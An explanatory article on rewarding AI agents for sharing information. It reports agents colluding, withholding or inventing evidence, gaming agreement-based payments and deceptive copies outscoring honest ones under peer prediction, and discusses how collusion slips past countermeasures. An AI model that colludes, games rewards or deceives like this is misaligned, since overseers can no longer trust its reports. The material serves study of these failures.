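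Replacing agents is equivalent to rotating staff. Cahyono kept the reward that favoured acceptance but replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer running the same model. Mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing different models, because similar agents coordinate more easily. When the newcomer ran a different model, mutual acceptance still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

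Rewards for confessing work by making colluders distrust each other. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Suppose two colluding AI agents each gain 1 point a round and expect to continue for ten more rounds. An agent that trusts its partner needs a reward of more than 10 points to report the collusion. But if the first to report escapes the penalty, an agent that expects its partner to report has a reason to report first, even without a reward. A very large reward could make it profitable to start colluding in order to report it. An agent also won't confess if it doesn't recognise its behaviour as collusion.

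Idowu and colleagues identify other difficulties that arise less often when investigating collusion between people. An investigator can trace a cartel's decisions to particular people, but it may be unclear which agent, or which part of its training, produced a joint behaviour. Developers can also copy, reset or retrain an agent, so its record may not follow it. And agents trained on similar data may behave alike without coordinating, which makes cooperation, coincidence and collusion hard to tell apart.

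Several of the proposed changes to market rules would also limit what agents can tell each other. Idowu and colleagues suggest restricting messages, giving agents different views of the situation and delaying news of what others have done. These measures suit rival sellers, which have little legitimate need to discuss prices, but in a hidden profile task they would block the exchange of evidence the group depends on. In Cahyono's experiment, a limit on messages stopped the agents from checking properly, and removing it worked better than penalties or new partners.

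## Can agents be paid for the information they contribute?

A contribution reward should let agents gain by helping others but not by idling. Contributions are hard to measure, however. In the three-agent example near the start, no agent earned anything when all three shared.

### Two ways to measure a contribution

That example used a difference reward, which is the group's result with the agent minus its result without the agent. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite work from 2001 for the idea. If *v*(*S*) is the result that a set *S* of agents would achieve and *N* is the whole group, agent *i* earns

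*D*ᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over more comparisons. If the agents join the group one at a time, each gets credit for how much the result improves when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a group earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In one case, two agents hold copies of the same clue, and either copy is enough to get the answer. In the other, each agent holds half of the clue, and the group needs both halves.

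| Clues | Result with one agent | Result with both | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Complementary | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

A difference reward gives each agent credit for how much the group's result would fall without it. If two agents have duplicate clues, removing either one changes nothing, so both rewards are zero even though the clue was essential. If their clues are complementary, removing either agent ruins the result, so each gets full credit and the rewards add up to twice what the group earned. Shapley values, which average what each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join, always add up to the group's result. The first agent to join gets the point if the clues are duplicates, and the last agent gets it if they are complementary. Each agent is first in half of the orders and last in the other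 half, so each gets half a point in both cases.

In the three-agent hidden profile, any one agent's message is enough to give the majority the right answer. When everyone shares, the Shapley value therefore gives each agent a third of a point.

A difference reward of zero doesn't by itself make agents withhold information. The term subtracted from the group's result doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a change in the agent's behaviour changes its reward by the same amount as the group's result. Suppose two agents hold the same clue, and sending it carries a penalty of 0.1. Under the difference reward, an agent sends the clue if the other is silent, and stays silent to avoid the penalty if the other is sure to send it. Under the Shapley value, both send it, because a redundant message still earns ½.

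The Shapley value does better in other cases. If each half of a complementary clue costs 0.6 to send, the two agents would spend 1.2 to earn 1. Under the difference reward, an agent that expects its partner to send gains 0.4 by sending too, so both may send. Under the Shapley value, each agent would earn 0.5 for sending at a cost of 0.6, so neither sends.

The double credit matters most when the rewards are real money or training targets. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with three agents whose joint result is worth 14. Their difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3 add up to 15, while their Shapley values of 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67 add up to 14.

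### Does the Shapley value reward copying?

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values to train teams of language models, but they report no experiments. They argue that an agent that duplicates another's work would earn almost nothing. This is true of an agent that only repeats another agent's message. It adds nothing in any order of joining, because it has nothing to repeat until the other agent joins, and by then the team already has the information. But two agents that each found the clue independently split the credit equally, as in the table.

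Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, chose the Shapley value partly because it gives duplicates some credit. They treated several attempts by one model at the same maths problem as a team, and valued the team by how many different correct solutions it found. A difference reward gives similar solutions little or no credit, because removing one leaves the others, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit among them. With the Shapley reward, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.9% on five sets of maths problems, eight points more than with DAPO, a standard training method. The attempts never exchanged messages, so the result doesn't show that such a reward makes agents share information.

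*SAVOIR* (2026) applies the same formula to the individual remarks in a social conversation. Dividing the final score among the remarks by Shapley value improved goal achievement by 4.2% compared with having a language model judge how much credit each remark deserved. The improvement rose to 7.5% when the method also estimated how each remark affected the rest of the conversation.

Either way of dividing credit is only as good as the score it divides. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, consider groups that compile a list of findings, and calculate how sure an agent must be before adding a claim raises the group's expected score. Suppose the list has eight claims, six of them true, and there are twelve true findings in all:

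| Group's score | Add a claim if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| Share of true findings on the list | 0% |
| F1, which also counts false claims | 30% |
| One point per true claim, minus one per false claim | 50% |
| One point per true claim, minus three per false claim | 75% |

The F1 score here is 2 × 6/(8 + 12) = 0.6, and the threshold is always half of the current score. Withholding a doubtful claim may therefore help the group under one score and hurt it under another.

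### What would have happened otherwise?

To calculate an agent's contribution, someone has to know how the group would have done without it. For ten agents, difference rewards require ten reruns, each leaving out a different agent. Exact Shapley values require the result for each of the 1,024 possible subsets of agents, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample of the orders in which agents could join the group.

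A rerun without one agent's message can also mislead, because the other agents respond differently and some of the change in the result may be chance. Yang and colleagues propose limiting this by replaying the original conversation up to the missing agent's first turn and fixing the random seeds after that.

To avoid reruns, Jiang and colleagues have a language model trace which statements in a finished conversation support the final answer. They then compute Shapley values from that map. In one of their examples, agent B supplies the key evidence and agent E uses it to write the answer. Three other agents add background, a paraphrase and a long summary that the answer doesn't need. B and E split the credit, and the others get none. In a medical task with three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every subset, and its rankings of the agents largely agreed with the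 exhaustive ones (a correlation of 0.81). The map depends on the judgement of the model that draws it, and they don't claim that there is only one correct map.

Records of past conversations may not even show whether a message helped or hurt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves this with an example that fits a team of agents. Suppose an agent sends a message in half of all cases, for reasons that don't appear in the log, and the team always succeeds. Perhaps the team would have failed without the message in the cases where the agent sent it, and the message would have made no difference in the others. Sending it then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. Or perhaps the message made no difference where the agent sent it but would have caused failure in the other cases, so sending it lowers the rate by 50 points. The log is the same in both situations. The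 remedy is to restore the exact state before the message and continue both with and without it.

### Training with difference rewards

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tested a difference reward on pairs of small models solving maths problems. One model, the thinker, writes out some reasoning, and the other, the solver, reads it and answers. The thinker's reward is based on the pair's result minus the solver's result when it answers alone. The solver's reward combines the pair's result with the solver's result alone, because removing the solver would leave no answer.

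The table compares accuracy after training with a shared reward and after training with the difference reward:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 61.0% | 20.0% → 35.0% | 43.9% → 41.6% | 13.6% → 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% → 53.4% | 25.0% → 35.0% | 38.7% → 39.5% | 16.5% → 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% → 77.6% | 57.5% → 45.0% | 57.7% → 59.7% | 24.6% → 26.1% |
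| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% → 79.4% | 42.5% → 52.5% | 58.7% → 57.4% | 26.8% → 27.9% |

Most results improved, but the gains on MATH500 are only one or two points, and the large swings on AMC23 come from only 40 questions. Each figure is from a single run. With a different training algorithm, the difference reward beat the shared reward in four of ten comparisons, tied in three and lost in three. The difference reward also required more computation, because the solver had to answer every problem alone as well.

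The gains may be small because the thinker had little to contribute. Removing it from three of the trained pairs lowered accuracy on MATH500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. Both agents also saw the whole problem, so the experiment tested whether credit improves effort, not whether it leads agents to share private information.

### Paying for each fact

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (October 2026) addresses private information. Its method, CoSIR, trains agents on an artificial task in which a program can calculate the value of every fact.

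A team of two to four agents has to choose the best of four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. In 45% of the training tasks, the ratings that everyone sees favour a wrong option, as in a hidden profile. The agents discuss the options in ordinary sentences, and another program identifies the ratings they mention or ask for.

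The evaluator then works out what each agent should believe. It considers every complete table that fits the ratings the agent knows and has a single best option, treats these tables as equally likely, and calculates the probability that each option is best. The team surprisal is

Φ = −Σ log₂ *P*(right option | what agent *i* knows),

summed over all the agents. It falls as agents have more reason to believe in the right option, and it is zero when all of them should be certain.

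A message's value is how much it lowers the team surprisal. Suppose only agent 1 knows that option A has a safety rating of +1, and this fact would raise the probability of the right option from ¼ to ½ for both agent 2 and agent 3. Each agent's surprisal would fall from 2 bits to 1, so the fact is worth 2 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows has no value. Listeners randomly miss 30% of ordinary messages, so the reward is 0.7 times the message's value, minus 0.01 for every rating mentioned. Agent 1 earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39 for sharing the fact.

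This resembles a market scoring rule, under which an agent with a complementary clue can gain by waiting until others have spoken. But CoSIR's training scores each message separately, so a decision to wait silently gets no credit for rewards the agent receives later.

When a message contains several ratings, CoSIR divides the credit among them by scaling their positive difference rewards to add up to the message's value. For example, if two ratings are worth 1 bit together but nothing alone, each has a difference reward of 1 bit, which CoSIR scales to half a bit. If either rating alone would provide the full bit, both difference rewards are zero, so CoSIR uses the Shapley value instead, which also gives each rating half a bit.

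### Invented facts, questions and answers

An agent could raise the team's confidence in the right option by inventing a rating. CoSIR therefore rewards a rating only if it is true and the speaker either saw it in its own part of the table or heard it from another agent. A lucky guess earns nothing for its information. The speaker loses 0.05 for an invented rating even if it happens to help, and more if it misleads the team. An agent that accurately repeats someone else's false report loses only the usual 0.01.

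True facts can also mislead for a while. If the best option has a poor safety rating but good ratings on everything else, an agent that mentions safety first makes it look worse. CoSIR doesn't penalise this beyond the 0.01, because a larger penalty would teach agents to hide evidence against the option that turns out to be best.

Agents also earn rewards for good questions. The reward for a request is the fall in team surprisal that a truthful reply would cause, up to 2 bits, multiplied by the chance that the agent with the answer will speak again. For example, agent 2 could earn up to 2 bits by asking for option A's safety rating before agent 1 mentions it. An agent that can answer a request but doesn't loses 0.10 each time it speaks, which penalises one kind of withholding.

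Finally, each agent privately names an option and adds up the ratings it knows for each of the four options. It earns the probability that its chosen option is best, given what it knows, plus the share of totals it calculated correctly. An agent that picks an option with a probability of 0.6 and gets three of the four totals right earns 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35. This reward doesn't depend on which option is actually best, so an agent isn't penalized if incomplete evidence leads it to the wrong one.

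### What the training changed

The experimenters trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other collaborative tasks, including HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' set of hidden profiles. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same rating tables with a reward for the team's final result. The table adds up the scores on the seven tasks, so the maximum is 700:

| Model | Before training | Reward for team's result | CoSIR |
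|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

Qwen3-8B scored an average of three points higher per task with CoSIR than with the team reward, a difference well beyond the variation between test runs. On HiddenBench, it scored 64.2% before training, 67.3% with the team reward and 75.0% with CoSIR. Gemma, however, did slightly better on HiddenBench with the team reward.

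The difference in results may be partly due to the amount of feedback, not just what was rewarded. CoSIR scored 16 possible messages at every turn, while the team reward gave one score to a whole discussion, so the models trained with CoSIR received far more feedback from the same number of games.

Agents shared more of their private facts after training. On HiddenBench, disclosure rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. Agents also shared earlier. Qwen3-8B disclosed 69.0% of the facts in its first message, up from 61.1% before training.

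In one task, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents never mentioned that one site had lost its backup generator or that another was the only one with a full staff. The team chose a building with half its roof missing. After training, both agents mentioned these facts in the first round, and the team chose correctly.

However, GPT-5 mini, which judged the conversations, found withholding in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% after. These figures combine three models and three sets of tasks, and a conversation counts if the judge sees any serious withholding, so agents may share a few more facts without changing the verdict. The same judge found that agents ignored a colleague's input in 26.3% of conversations before training and 22.8% after, and went ahead without a needed clarification in 36.4% before and 32.0% after. Part of the improvement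 in scores therefore probably came from agents making better use of what they heard.

Computing CoSIR's rewards requires knowing the full table, the right option and every possible table. Nobody can list these for a legal dispute or a computer failure. CoSIR therefore trains agents on tasks where the value of a fact can be computed, and relies on the habit of sharing information to carry over to other tasks, which it did only partly.

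### Paying for reports when nobody knows the answer

All the rewards so far require someone to score the group's result. If nobody can, a designer might pay agents for agreeing with one another. Suppose two agents check programs, half of which contain a bug. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both say "no bug" every time, they always agree and earn more.

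Peer prediction, which economists proposed in 2005, instead pays a report for what it reveals about other agents' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version with three roles. An expert, which is another language model, predicts one agent's report before and after seeing a second agent's report. The second agent earns

log *P*(other's report | own report) − log *P*(other's report).

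In the example, an honest report of a bug raises the expert's probability that the other agent will also report one from 0.5 to 0.68. Measured in bits, the payment is log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 if the two reports match and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 if they don't. The table gives an agent's average payment for different behaviour. The last two columns distinguish an expert that assumes honesty from one that has learned how the agents really behave:

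| Behaviour | Pay for agreement | Peer prediction, expert assumes honesty | Peer prediction, expert knows the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| This agent always says "no bug", the other is honest | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Both always say "no bug" | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they believe | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a well-informed expert, empty agreement pays nothing. It is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner always says "no bug" can't reveal anything about the partner's reports and earns zero whatever it says. Honesty is also an equilibrium and pays more, but two agents that consistently reverse their answers earn just as much as two honest ones.

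Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives an agent a higher reward than the honest equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Their proof also assumes that the expert is rewarded for accurate predictions, which gives it a reason to learn how the agents really behave. An expert that keeps assuming the agents are honest would give two agents 0.44 for always saying "no bug", more than four times what they would get by being honest.

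### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu's team first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then, without using the correct answers, they trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped train.

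Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Experts much smaller than the agents often did well. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B got the higher score on 80% of questions. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on the report it sees, and a misleading report does more damage to its prediction. But the success rate didn't fall steadily as the expert got larger. For Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher 80% of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 74% with one of its own size.

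How well the method works also depends on the subject. Across areas of mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where more accurate models tended to score lower.

Qiu and colleagues' proof covers only an agent that deceives alone. In a test with four agents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive agents scored better. A much smaller expert handled a deceptive majority better. The deceptive agents didn't need to conspire to outscore the honest ones, so several copies of a model with the same mistaken belief might also outscore a model that is right.

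Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a payment that needs no expert. Three models of about 7 billion parameters each label answers as right or wrong. For each pair of models, a program divides the questions into two batches and counts the four combinations of labels in each batch. If *a* is the number of answers that both call right, *d* the number that both call wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement, the batch scores

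*ad* − *bc*,

and the payment is the product of the two batch scores.

Suppose a batch of four answers has *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, so it scores 2. If the other batch has two answers that both models mark as right and two that both mark as wrong, it scores 4, and the payment is 8. If a model marks every answer as right, two of the four counts are zero, which reduces the payment to zero. A model can still lie systematically without reducing the payment, because reversing all its labels changes the sign of both batch scores and leaves their product the same. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the models start close to honest and change only a little.

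After ten rounds in which the models adjusted their labels to earn more, their majority vote was more accurate than with the best of four other methods:

| Questions | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

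The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks, since random guessing among four options would score 25%. On MMLU, the three models scored 42% to 63% before the adjustment and 68% to 69% after it. They may have become more truthful, but such similar scores could also mean that weaker models adopted stronger models' labels. The theory assumes that the models' errors are independent once the truth is known. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify this assumption by running the models separately, but models run separately can still make the same mistakes.

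### Private evidence and peer prediction

Peer prediction pays agents for reporting to whoever collects the answers, so it best suits agents that check the same work without talking to each other. If the two agents in the earlier example could talk beforehand, they could toss a coin for each program and both report the result. An expert that learned this pattern would pay each of them 1 bit per program, ten times what they would earn by being honest, even though their reports would contain no information about bugs. Preventing this requires restricting conversation, but a team with scattered evidence needs to talk.

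Peer prediction also pays agents for what their evidence has in common with other agents' evidence, and private information may have nothing in common with it. In the earlier example, the answer is the XOR of two random bits. Neither bit helps predict the other, so peer prediction would pay nothing for reporting them.
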